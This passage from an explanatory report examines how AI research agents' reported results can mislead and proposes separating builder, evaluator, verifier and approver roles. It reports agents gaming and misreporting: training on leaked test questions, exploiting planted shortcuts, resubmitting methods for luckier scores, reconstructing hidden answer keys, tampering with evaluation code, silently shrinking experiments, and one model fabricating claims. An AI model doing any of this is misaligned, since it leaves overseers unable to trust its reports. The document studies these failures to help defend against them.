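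Finally, the checker repeats the search with decoys, which are false values close to the real one. For 54.0%, the ten decoys run from 53.0% to 55.0% in steps of 0.2 percentage points, leaving out 54.0%. The checker certifies the claim only if 54.0% scores higher than all ten. If the files hold dozens of similar accuracies with similar labels, a decoy will often score just as high, so the match for 54.0% could be a coincidence.

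One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749. The checker certified it because it matched an entry labelled as entropy, with a match score of 0.38, and no decoy scored close to that. Another paper reported an encoder's result as 0.1000. That value occurs 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, with a score of 0.11. The checker did not certify the number, and human labellers also judged that it did not come from the stated experiment.

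Of the 85 claims the checker certified, human annotators had traced 78 to the right source (92%). The team fixed the rules before labelling anything, and the result on held-out papers was 27 of 29. Most of the gain over simple matching comes from comparing words. The decoys did not help catch the mistakes these agents made, but they cut the share of deliberately false values the checker would certify from 18.9% to 1.3%, so they would matter more with an agent that invents numbers.

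The checker is less suited to catching mix-ups between closely related results. In the example above, the report calls 54% an average, but it is the third seed's result. The 0.45 is still far over the threshold, so the checker would accept the error unless a decoy happened to match as well.

### What to do with the claims it cannot certify

Because of this caution, the checker certifies only about 23% of the reported results in a typical paper. (The share in the labelled sample is higher because the team deliberately included more certified claims.) Most of the rest are fine, so treating "not verified" as "false" would usually be a mistake. Annotators traced 19 of 31 uncertified claims to the right source in the papers kept aside, and 61 of 95 in the earlier sample.

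The team looked at 37 good claims that the checker had missed. In 13 cases the checker found the correct entry, but the sentence contained several numbers and the extra words lowered the score. In 18 others a different entry, often a log line, scored higher, and in the remaining 6 the decoys matched equally well. These faults in labelling and phrasing don't make the claims less true.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the job to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it the same material as the annotators, namely the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best matches. The table compares the methods on 129 claims that the team had not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

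| Method | Claims accepted | Traceable among them | Precision | Share of the 94 traceable claims found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Checker and language model agree | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

The language model finds almost all the supported claims at the same precision as the more cautious checker, but it lets more errors through. Over all 211 labelled results, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers (36%), all of them misattributions, while the checker accepted 7 (13%). The team suggests having the checker certify what it can and the language model sort the rest for human review. That seems sensible where a wrong number would do serious harm, though the language model alone might be enough for a quick first reading.

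The team ran the checker on 99 of the papers. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% in those of the other seven agents. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 14%, although the official judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. The judge has only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, so it may have checked mainly the headline figures, which Opus usually got right. The team has not labelled enough of Opus's numbers to test this hypothesis.

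Certification means only that a number matches a recorded result. If a test script writes a hard-coded 0.85 into a well-labelled results file, the checker may certify it, because the fault is in the code. The checker also cannot judge a statement that contains no numbers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 helped to prepare the paper. The model presented accurate tables from the results files, but it misdescribed the purpose of one script and wrongly stated that the study lacked a particular test. After the author noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents, the model conceded that it had fabricated these claims.

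## Scores that do not measure real improvement

Suppose now that the report is correct. The final checkpoint answered 270 of the 500 questions correctly, the 54% score comes from the run the agent names, and the agent did all the work it describes. The researcher can still be wrong to conclude that fine-tuning made the model better at the task, because a score can rise for other reasons.

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The term covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. In the crudest form, an agent edits the scoring code and leaves the model unchanged, which gives what *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) calls "better numbers" rather than "better models". A locked evaluator, meaning scoring code and test data that the agent cannot change, prevents this, but a model that has memorised the test will still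 score highly.

### Test questions in the training data

Rank and colleagues built PostTrainBench to measure how well agents do the job in the running example. Each agent received a small base model (one that can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions), a benchmark to improve on, one GPU (the kind of processor that trains models) and ten hours. It had to find its own training data and write its own training code, and it was told not to train on the test questions. The leading agents attempted each of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark three times.

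The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions tuned by the models' own developers. A language model inspected the code and training data of every run, and any run in which it found cheating received the untrained model's score.

When the team extended the test to more agents, this judge flagged contamination (test data in training) 23 times across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of the flags in 84 runs. Some agents loaded the test questions directly. Others copied questions into scripts that supposedly generated new examples, or looked up which questions the model had got wrong and wrote training examples to match. In one case, the contamination came from a public dataset that already contained problems derived from the benchmark, which is harder to detect.

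An agent can also contaminate a model by mistake. One of the seven benchmarks has a public dataset whose "train" split contains the evaluation questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this and trained on them.

Even a small leak could explain the 54% in the running example. Suppose 40 of the 500 test questions got into the training data and the model memorised the answers. It gets all 40 right, plus the 230 of the other 460 that it would have got right before training. That makes 270, or 54%. If the researcher knows which questions leaked, she can leave them out, and the score falls back to 230 out of 460, or 50%.

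The leaked questions may be hard to find. A script that looks for exact copies misses reworded questions, as Prasad, Anto and colleagues point out in *BAITBENCH* (2026). A language-model judge can catch some of these, but it can miss others or flag questions that were not leaked.

The agent with the highest score was also flagged most often, which leads Rank and colleagues to suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a trend is thin, because the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 21.6% and was never flagged. But the problem persists in newer agents, since some papers in *Into the Unknown* failed for using held-out data.

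Explicit bans on specific cheats seem to reduce cheating. Prasad and colleagues ran PostTrainBench on a coding benchmark, with Claude as the agent, and saw no cheating in four runs under the original rules. When they removed the four rules that forbid specific cheats, the agent cheated in four of five runs, with scores as high as 99.4%. This is only rough evidence, because there were just nine runs and they differed in length and in the model the agent was training.

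### Shortcuts in the data

A score can mislead even when no test question has leaked. The data may contain a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answers on the test but not in the situations the researcher cares about. BAITBENCH is a set of three artificial prediction tasks, each with a planted shortcut.

One of the tasks works like a shop's sales table, in which each row describes a customer's visit and the agent has to predict the amount spent:

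amount = part that depends on the row's features + fixed offset for that customer + noise

The offsets are random, so nobody can predict one for a new customer. But the same customers appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can get a very good score by averaging each customer's past amounts, without learning much about what makes people spend. In another task, each test row has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer. In the last task, the labels are coin flips, so no method can reliably beat 50% without cheating.

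The agent sees its score on the public test. Prasad and colleagues also compute a score on a held-out set, which is test data that the agent never sees. They have removed the shortcut from this set. If the public score is much better than the held-out score, the improvement is not real.

Seven agents each ran 180 tasks, and two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged every run from its code, its log and both scores. On average, the judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the overlapping customers, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. In the coin-flip runs classed as hacking, accuracy was typically 25 percentage points lower on the held-out set, and in the other runs it was half a point lower. The judges had seen the held-out scores, so this gap does not independently confirm their verdicts.

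Both judges come from model families that were also under test. To check for favouritism, the team had GLM-5.2 judge all the runs again, because its developer had no agent in the experiment. GLM-5.2 classed 59.5% of the runs as reward hacking. The team also compared how lenient each original judge was towards its own family and towards the others, and found no significant difference.

Half of the runs included an extra rule warning against leaked data, duplicates and overlapping entities such as the repeated customers. The rule lowered the average rate by only 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5).

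| Agent | Reward hacking without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

GPT-5.4 accounts for most of the improvement. Kimi K2.5's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs.

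The 57.1% is best read as a measure of how often the score misleads, not of how often agents cheat on purpose. Without the extra rule, the agent's stated goal was simply the lowest error. The instructions banned using the test labels, but not looking up a customer's history. A shop that wants to predict spending by its existing customers should look up their history, and the score would mislead only a shop that expects new customers. The instructions did not specify whether the model was for existing or new customers. The judges also counted cases where ordinary optimisation had led the agent to the shortcut.

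That excuse is weaker for the runs with the rule, where the rate was still 54%. In the runs that both judges classed as hacking, a further judge looked for signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut or questioned its method. For six of the seven agents, it found such signs in at least 88% of these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the validity of its approach in about a third of its hacking runs but still submitted the result, and a researcher who sees only the score would not know about those doubts.

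Prasad and colleagues also tried asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, but the rate barely changed, from 55.6% without the request to 56.3% with it. In an earlier trial on PostTrainBench, simply telling agents to log experiments had seemed to stop the cheating, which fell from two of three runs to none of three. BAITBENCH did not test this effect because its agents kept a log in every condition, so the evidence that logging by itself changes an agent's behaviour comes from those six runs.

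Agents also find shortcuts that nobody planted. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. For example, if the weaker model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct training labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

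*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had no access to the correct labels and sent their predictions to a separate server for scoring.

That result came from a dataset of chat responses, which the team used because it was harder to game than the maths and coding datasets. On the maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, states that the team detected and disqualified such entries. The team had tried to remove exploitable patterns beforehand, but nobody on it predicted the ones the agents found. Held-out data exposes a shortcut only if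 the shortcut fails on that data, and some of these patterns also held in the separate test data, which the team had drawn from different sources.

A score can rise for a legitimate reason that isn't the one the researcher has in mind. One untrained model in PostTrainBench scored 8.5% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would give 25%. Base models often fail such tests because they do not answer in the required format. When Rank and colleagues included a few worked examples in the prompt, the untrained models' average score rose from 7.5% to 18.1%. Much of the best agent's 23.2% may therefore reflect formatting. In the running example, if the original model had given 20 right answers in a form that the test script could not read, teaching it the format would be enough to reach 270. That would help someone whose software needs the format, but it would not make the model's answers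 more accurate.

### Experiments that shrink along the way

An agent may also measure the right thing but run a smaller experiment than the researcher asked for. Suppose she wants to know whether a new fine-tuning method beats the usual one when each has 20,000 training examples. The machine runs out of memory, so the agent uses 1,000 examples for each method. Both score 51%, and the agent reports that the methods perform equally well. The scores are correct, but the new method might need more data to show an advantage.

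The report then contains an overclaim if it gives the number as 20,000, or an omission if it gives no number.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, looked for such changes in 30 attempts to reproduce published machine-learning experiments. The code ran properly in 93% of the attempts, but only 13 of the 30 were free of the faults the team looked for. The faults, several of which could occur in one attempt, were:

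- stopping early while claiming a full test (16 attempts), as when an agent tested one of three required configurations;
- changing the set-up without saying so (6), as when an agent could not download a pretrained model and trained one from scratch instead;
- replacing the method itself with something trivial (5), as when a simple lookup took the place of a text generator that would not run;
- running the experiment at so small a scale that its conclusion reversed (4);
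- saving correct results under non-standard names (2).

Reporting correct results under the wrong names is a nuisance for software but does not make the science misleading. The attempts that reversed the original conclusions are more worrying. In small-scale runs, simple image models did better than U-Net, a well-known design, but the original paper found the opposite. An organisation that relied on such a run might abandon a good method.

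Yu and colleagues propose a file, written before the work starts, that lists what the agent must not change, including the required components and the minimum amount of data. If the machine runs out of memory, the agent is allowed to process the data in smaller batches but not to shrink the images. After the run, a reviewer can compare what the agent did with the file.

The team also switched off parts of its checking system one at a time. The system's average quality score was 44.2 with all the checks on. It fell by only 0.7 points without the check that compared final numbers with the original paper's, and by 5.5 points without the check on whether the experiment still tested the intended claim. The team scored its own system on a small set of tasks, but the result is plausible because an agent can reach a number close to the expected one by the wrong method.

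### The best of twenty runs

The running example can go wrong even without a leak, shortcut or shrunken experiment. Suppose the agent fine-tunes the model 20 times with different settings and reports the best checkpoint, but none of the settings helps. All 20 checkpoints have a true accuracy of 50%, meaning each would get half of an endless supply of similar questions right.

On a test of 500 questions, each score will differ somewhat from 50% by chance. The usual size of the difference is the standard error:

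standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0224, or 2.24 percentage points

If the errors of the 20 runs are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average lie about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. (The 1.87 is the average maximum of 20 random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one.) The expected best score is therefore

50 + 1.87 × 2.24 ≈ 54.2%

Suppose an agent does 20 training runs, none of which changes the model's true accuracy of 50%, and tests each resulting checkpoint on 500 questions. Each checkpoint has about a 4% chance of getting 270 or more questions right, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 56%. If one does, the agent can truthfully report that its best checkpoint scored 54%, even though the improvement is due to luck.

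The problem grows with the number of attempts and shrinks with the number of questions. The table shows the expected best score when the true accuracy is always 50%.

| Number of runs | Test of 500 questions | Test of 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 54.2% | 52.1% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 52.8% |

In practice the errors are not fully independent, because all the checkpoints come from the same model and answer the same questions. If the test is slightly easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't widen the gap between the best score and the rest. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the expected best score falls from 54.2% to about 53%.

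Picking the best run is still worthwhile if some settings do help. Suppose the true accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of one point. Their variance is then 1, while the variance from chance is 2.24², or about 5, so on average only a sixth of the best run's lead over 50% is real. The best of 20 would score about 54.6% but have a true accuracy of about 50.8%, so an agent that reported the score would overstate the gain about sixfold.

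The best attempt can score far higher than a typical one. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on long tasks, describes a case from its development in which the best of 311 submissions scored 1,501 and the average was 484. Its developers revised or removed the tasks where they found such problems.

Some agents knowingly exploit chance. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce unwanted behaviour, such as deception or flattery, in small models. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods they tried, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent reasoned that the process was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

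The 2.4% is far below BAITBENCH's 57.1%, but the agents here had fewer opportunities to cheat. They never saw the test examples, and a monitor had to approve their code before each run, whereas BAITBENCH put an opportunity to cheat in every task. The difference therefore does not show that newer models are more honest.

Selection can inflate a result even when an agent does not cheat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that their agents' best score for each type of behaviour is biased upwards, because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. Readers can allow for this bias if a report gives the number of attempts, but not if they are told only that fine-tuning raised accuracy from 50% to 54%.

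### Testing the winner on fresh questions

The researcher can correct for selection by keeping a second set of 500 questions away from the agent. The agent picks its best checkpoint on the original set, and she tests only that checkpoint on the second set. If the 54% was luck, the expected score on the second set is 50%, because that luck does not carry over to new questions.

The fresh score also has a standard error of 2.24 points, so 500 questions are barely enough to confirm a real gain of four points. With 2,000 questions the standard error is 1.12 points, and a score of 54% would be hard to explain by chance.

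Anthropic ran a harder version of this test on the methods from its April experiment. The agents had developed the methods on chat data, and the team then tried two of the best on maths and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. The top method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on maths and made results worse on coding. The improvement was therefore partly real, but the 0.97 alone would have overstated how widely the methods work.

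The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not extracted good enough signals from the larger model, so the method may still work there. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but the researchers' own account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the method that scored 0.97 had failed at full scale, but the team does not appear to have tested it at that scale.

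A held-out set gives a fair result only while nobody uses it to make choices. Suppose the winner fails on the fresh questions, so the agent trains another candidate and the researcher tests it on the same questions. If she keeps doing this and accepts the first candidate to reach 54%, she again has about a 56% chance of accepting one of 20 useless candidates. She is now using the fresh set to select a candidate, even though the agent has never seen its questions.

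This happened in the April experiment, where the agents could request as many scores as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set (data for choosing between methods). Some agents also worked out the correct labels of individual test items from changes in the score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still did the same things.

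With enough feedback, an agent can reconstruct a whole answer key. During the development of *EdgeBench*, one agent made more than 400 submissions on a physics task and used the error reports to recover the hidden answers. It got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner guard against this by using three separate kinds of test. The agents see their scores on three to five benchmarks, combined so that a method with no improvement on one of them scores zero overall. The researchers then choose among the leading methods using a held-out benchmark that the agents don't know exists. Finally, they test the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit that simulates difficult conversations and plays no part in the selection.

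Their results suggest that agents can find real improvements under these conditions. For all ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, the method that scored highest on the agents' own benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement did not carry over.

In the running example, the researcher could copy this arrangement by splitting her questions into three sets. The agent could use the first any number of times, she would use the second to choose between a few finalists, and she would use the third only once, for the final test. Each set would be smaller than the original, so its scores would be noisier. After using a set for a decision, she could still give it to the agent for practice, but she would need new questions for the next final test.

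### When the next round builds on the winner

A false gain does more damage when other work depends on it. Suppose the next round starts from the new checkpoint with 54% as the baseline to beat, but the checkpoint's true accuracy is still 50%. Another agent then finds a method that raises true accuracy to 52%. On a test of 500 questions, the improved checkpoint will score below 54% about four times in five. The team will then probably drop the method, believing it made the model worse.

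The error can also grow over successive rounds of training. A checkpoint that scores highest by luck got certain questions right by chance, and models trained from it will tend to keep some of those answers. If the team reuses the same 500 questions, the next round starts with that advantage, and selecting the top score again adds more luck. Recorded accuracy may rise each round while accuracy on new questions stays the same. Wen and colleagues saw an agent work this way, trying many random seeds, keeping the model with the best score and using it to train the next generation.

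Contamination can pass from one model to the next in the same way. If a checkpoint has memorised 40 test questions, models trained from it are likely to retain many of them, even when their own training data is clean. Someone who inspected only the latest round's data would not find the contamination.

The risk is greatest in systems that keep a pool of candidate programs, pick the highest-scoring ones as parents and have a language model write variations on them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single candidate with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, which spreads its trick through the pool and makes further search pointless. The paper's system has a separate agent inspect each candidate's code after scoring and bars suspected hacks from becoming parents.

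A team that fine-tunes models can apply the same principle by testing each winner on fresh questions before anyone trains from it, and recording that score as the new baseline. The extra test takes minutes or hours. If the team finds the fault several rounds later, it has to go back to the last sound checkpoint, repeat the training, and reconsider the methods it rejected for failing to beat 54%.

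## Separating who builds, who measures and who approves

A score on fresh test questions is trustworthy only if the agent cannot read the questions or change the script that computes the score. In the running example so far, one agent has trained the model, run the test and written the report, all from one account. The researcher can change this through separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that nobody can both produce a result and certify it.

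### Origins in bookkeeping and computer security

Bookkeepers divided duties long before computers. If one clerk orders goods, confirms their delivery and pays the supplier, he can pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrive. He can also mistakenly pay for 100 boxes when only 90 came. A firm can guard against both by having a storekeeper count the boxes and a third person pay only if the order, the count and the invoice agree.

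In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought this practice into computer security with their paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military systems mainly controlled who could read secrets, while businesses worried more about fraud and error in their records. Clark and Wilson used a purchase much like the one above as an example. They also proposed a rule for software: whoever certifies a program that changes the records must not be able to run it on them. Specialists in security and auditing held a workshop in response that October, and its proceedings are available as NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

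Today separation of duties is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards. An organisation must write down which duties it wants to separate and set access rights to match. For example, the staff who administer access rights should not also administer audit functions. NIST presents the control as a safeguard against abuse, especially by one person acting alone, while bookkeepers also separate duties to catch mistakes.

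The storekeeper can catch a mistake just by counting the boxes himself. But to prevent abuse, somebody must also control a step that the clerk cannot bypass, such as the payment.

AC-5 refers to the duties of "individuals", but the neighbouring control, which limits users to the access they need, also covers "processes acting on behalf of users", such as agents. An agent that runs under the researcher's own account has all her access rights, and the computer cannot distinguish its actions from hers.

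### The argument for an independent measure

The case for applying this separation to agents has two premises: agents work towards whatever is scored, and whoever can change the measure can change the result. If both are true, someone other than the agent being scored should control the measure.

Agents often pursue a higher score at the expense of the task. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) describes a system in which agents search for better solutions to open research problems and a program scores their attempts. The agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. Agents don't always do this, however. The second-best agent in PostTrainBench was never flagged for cheating.

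The case for separating these roles does not depend on agents being dishonest. Suppose a test script has one bug that lowers the score and another that raises it. The low score looks wrong, so the agent investigates and fixes the bug that caused it. The result then looks good, so the agent stops looking and the bug that raises the score remains. People make this mistake too, even when they are honest.

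Self-improving agents offer a test of the other premise, because they rewrite their own harness, sometimes including the code that measures them. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, had a language model inspect published runs from four such systems and from ScientistOne, Google's automated research system. The model looked for edits that undermined how the system ran, measured, selected or recorded its results. It reported such edits in every system, with the share of iterations affected ranging from 18.3% (AFlow) to 84.6% (ADAS).

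Some of these findings are false alarms. In a trial with planted edits, the auditing model found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If its errors are independent, it would wrongly flag about 18% of iterations that contain three such harmless edits, so AFlow's rate could be mostly false alarms. False alarms are less likely to explain HyperAgents' 73.6% rate, because that would take about 20 suspicious-looking but harmless edits in every iteration.

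Wang and colleagues count an edit as tampering if it breaks a rule, such as the rule that a record must match the result it represents, whether or not the edit raised the agent's score. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings of tampering were in evaluation code. In another system, DGM, 30% were in the code that keeps records. Locking the test script would therefore not prevent all of it. In both systems, some of the edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations.

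Somebody who can change the measure can change the result only if nobody compares the changed measure with the original. The researcher could let the agent freely edit a copy of the test script, as long as she computes the official score with her own copy. A score can also rise without any change to the measure, as happens with contamination and shortcuts, so an independent measure is necessary but not enough.

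The party that checks an agent's work can be a program instead of a person. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a separate trusted process loads a fixed evaluator and computes the score itself, and nothing a candidate program outputs can count as a score. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), language models propose what to check and examine the evidence, but an ordinary program computes every verdict. That program reports any check that failed or could not run as "not verified".

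A separate party that takes over measurement can also get it wrong. In one of Ganesan's runs, an agent wrote a scoring program that ranked worse solutions above better ones. The program passed three checks: a trial on cases with known answers, an attempt by another agent to get invalid solutions accepted, and a recalculation of the final result by an agent that never saw the program. The checks tested whether the program accepted valid solutions, but not whether it scored better ones higher.

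### What the builder knows

One objection to separating these roles is that the builder knows the work best. The agent that built the model has read the training data and seen the model's wrong answers, so it may be the first to notice a faulty test. An outsider who doesn't understand the task might keep using that test for months.

The agent can still contribute what it knows without controlling how the model is measured. Suppose it notices a real bug in the test script, which rejects "1/2" when the answer key has "0.5". It repairs the script and retests its new checkpoint, which now gets 282 questions right (56.4%) instead of 270. If it compares this with the old baseline of 50%, the gain appears to be 6.4 points. But the original model also wrote some of its answers as fractions, and it gets 260 right (52%) with the repaired script, so the real difference is 4.4 points.

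The agent should therefore report the bug to whoever owns the evaluation, who should decide how to fix it and retest both models. The agent might also propose new test questions, as long as the owner adds others the agent has not seen.

Ganesan's system lets an agent write a whole scoring program if other parties test it before use. In the first of three fully automatic runs, the agent assigned to attack the program found that the record the system was trying to beat was out of date. Without that check, the system could have announced a discovery that someone else had already surpassed.

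### Four roles

The work in the running example divides into four roles:

- The builder trains the model and describes what it did. This is the agent.
- The owner of the evaluation chooses the questions, maintains the test script and produces the official score. This is the researcher.
- The verifier checks that the report agrees with the files and the transcript, and that the official score belongs to the right checkpoint. This could be a colleague or a separate agent.
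- The approver decides whether the checkpoint becomes the new baseline. This is the head of the team.

The table shows what each of them may do. "Write" includes permission to read.

| Item | Builder | Owner of the evaluation | Verifier | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and code | Write | Read | Read | Read |
| Checkpoint | Write until submission | Read | Read | Read |
| Practice questions and scores | Read | Write | Read | Read |
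| Test script and settings | Read | Write | Read | Read |
| Final test questions | None | Write | Read | None |
| Final score | None until the decision | Write | Read | Read |
| Report on the training | Write | Read | Read | Read |
| Verifier's findings | None until the decision | Read | Write | Read |
| Current baseline | Read | Read | Read | Write |

The agent reports only its training and its practice scores. The researcher attaches the final score herself, so the agent cannot mistype it or take it from the wrong run. The harness writes the transcript, which none of the four should be able to alter.

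The checkpoint needs protection after submission, because the agent could otherwise keep training it after the test. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents under strict permissions, in which one agent builds a program and another runs it. The second agent receives the program with its digest, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. In the same way, the researcher could record the digest of the checkpoint she tests, and the head of the team could approve only a checkpoint with that digest.

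Whether the agent that builds the model should see the test script is debatable. The agent needs to know what form the answers should take, and it can find bugs in the script. But Ganesan warns that agents are strong enough to game any scorer they can read. If the final score matters a great deal, the researcher might give the agent a written description of the answer format and withhold the script.

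One party can sometimes hold two roles. If the researcher also approves the checkpoint, the verifier can still catch her mistakes, but if she is also the verifier, nobody checks whether she tested the right file. The worst combination is builder and verifier, because the agent would then certify its own report.

### Credentials, write access, context and model

Assigning the roles does nothing by itself. A researcher could tell one agent to train the model and then, in the same session, to "act as an independent verifier". The agent would have the same permissions and assumptions, and would probably make the same mistakes. The researcher can separate four things, each of which protects against a different problem.

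Separate credentials give each party its own account and keys, so the organisation can tell who did what and grant each party different rights. The rest of the table depends on this, because a rule against the agent editing the test script has little effect if the agent can log in as the researcher. In *L3M*, an agent can pass rights to the agents it creates but can never grant any to itself.

Separate write access stops the builder from changing the evaluation, whether by accident or on purpose, even if the builder and the evaluation's owner are copies of the same model. It does not stop the builder from reading the final questions and training on them, so the researcher has to restrict read access as well.

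Separate context means that the verifier starts without the builder's conversation. Suppose the builder wrongly decided early on that a certain file held the baseline results. A verifier that has read the builder's explanation may accept the same file, while one that starts from the researcher's instructions has to find the baseline for itself. Ganesan's final checker works this way. It receives only the problem and the proposed solution and writes its own checking program, and the system then compares its result with the official one. The verifier's instructions should also come from the researcher, because a builder that writes them could pass on its mistaken assumption.

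Using a different model as the verifier may help catch mistakes that come from the builder model's training, although different models can share errors. This adds little protection if the verifier reads only the builder's report.

Separating write access is usually the best first step, because the operating system can enforce it without anyone judging the quality of the agent's work. Using fresh context and a different model only makes mistakes more likely to be found.

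### An experiment with locked evaluators

*RewardHackingAgents*, published in March 2026, measured what happens when an agent can edit the code that scores it. Each run began with a fresh folder containing a training script, a test script and data. The tasks were to predict credit risk, recognise images and classify sentences by sentiment. The agent proposed changes to the code, and software applied them, trained the model and ran the test. A reference program also computed the score for comparison.

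Atinafu and Cohen compared four arrangements. In the first, the agent could edit the test script and its training code could read the test data. In the second, which they call locking the evaluator, a trusted copy of the scoring code outside the agent's folder produced the official score. The third blocked access to the test data during training but left the test script editable. The fourth combined both protections.

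Two kinds of agent made changes. Scripted attackers deliberately interfered with the test and used the test data, in 120 runs per arrangement for each of two language models. Unscripted agents were told only to improve the score, in 240 runs per arrangement for each model. The results were the same for both models.

| Arrangement | Scripted: interference with the evaluator succeeded | Scripted: use of test data succeeded | Unscripted: score compromised |
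|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for the locked evaluator follow largely from the design, since the official score comes from a copy that the agent cannot reach and editing the other copy does not change it. The 50% is more informative, because nobody had asked those agents to interfere. Without a lock, half of the scores would have been unreliable.

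That rate pools two versions of the agent, so it could hide a large difference between them. Atinafu and Cohen also counted any change to the test script as attempted interference, even if the agent meant to repair a bug. To check for false alarms, they ran an agent that changed nothing. Their software never flagged it, but this doesn't show how the software would treat an honest repair. Even with no edits, the test script and the reference program gave different results in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. The software recorded those runs as inconclusive.

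The models were TinyLlama and a version of Qwen from 2024, both far weaker than the agents companies now use for research. The 50% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a current agent would interfere. The unscripted agents never tried to use the test data, but the stronger agents in PostTrainBench sometimes did, so a team that locks only the evaluator would risk an agent using that data.

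Locking the evaluator increased the median running time of the unscripted runs by roughly 25% to 31%, while blocking the test data alone added a few per cent. Both protections together added about 2% for the agent that changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to the extra trusted scoring, since agents that keep editing also trigger more tests. The added time should be a smaller share of a long training run. For example, repeating a ten-minute final test after nine hours of training adds about 2%.

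### When a model helps to repair its own tests

The roles are harder to keep apart when the model being tested is also the best tool available for the engineering work. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure.

On paper, Anthropic separates the roles well. Specialist teams test a model for dangerous capabilities and write a report. The Alignment Stress Testing team independently reviews and criticises the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decide which safety standard the model requires. But all of them rely on results from the same infrastructure, so a fault there could affect everyone's judgment.

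The four roles do not quite cover this case. In the running example, the small model only answers questions, and a different model does the building. But Opus 4.6 was being tested and also did work for the people who owned the tests. Such a case needs a further rule that prevents a model from changing its own tests unless another party checks the change.

Anthropic considered the risk small for Opus 4.6. It argued that its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and that it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. Some of the evidence for the second claim presumably came through infrastructure the model had helped to debug, which makes the argument somewhat circular. But Anthropic also had test results from outside organisations and reports from everyday use.

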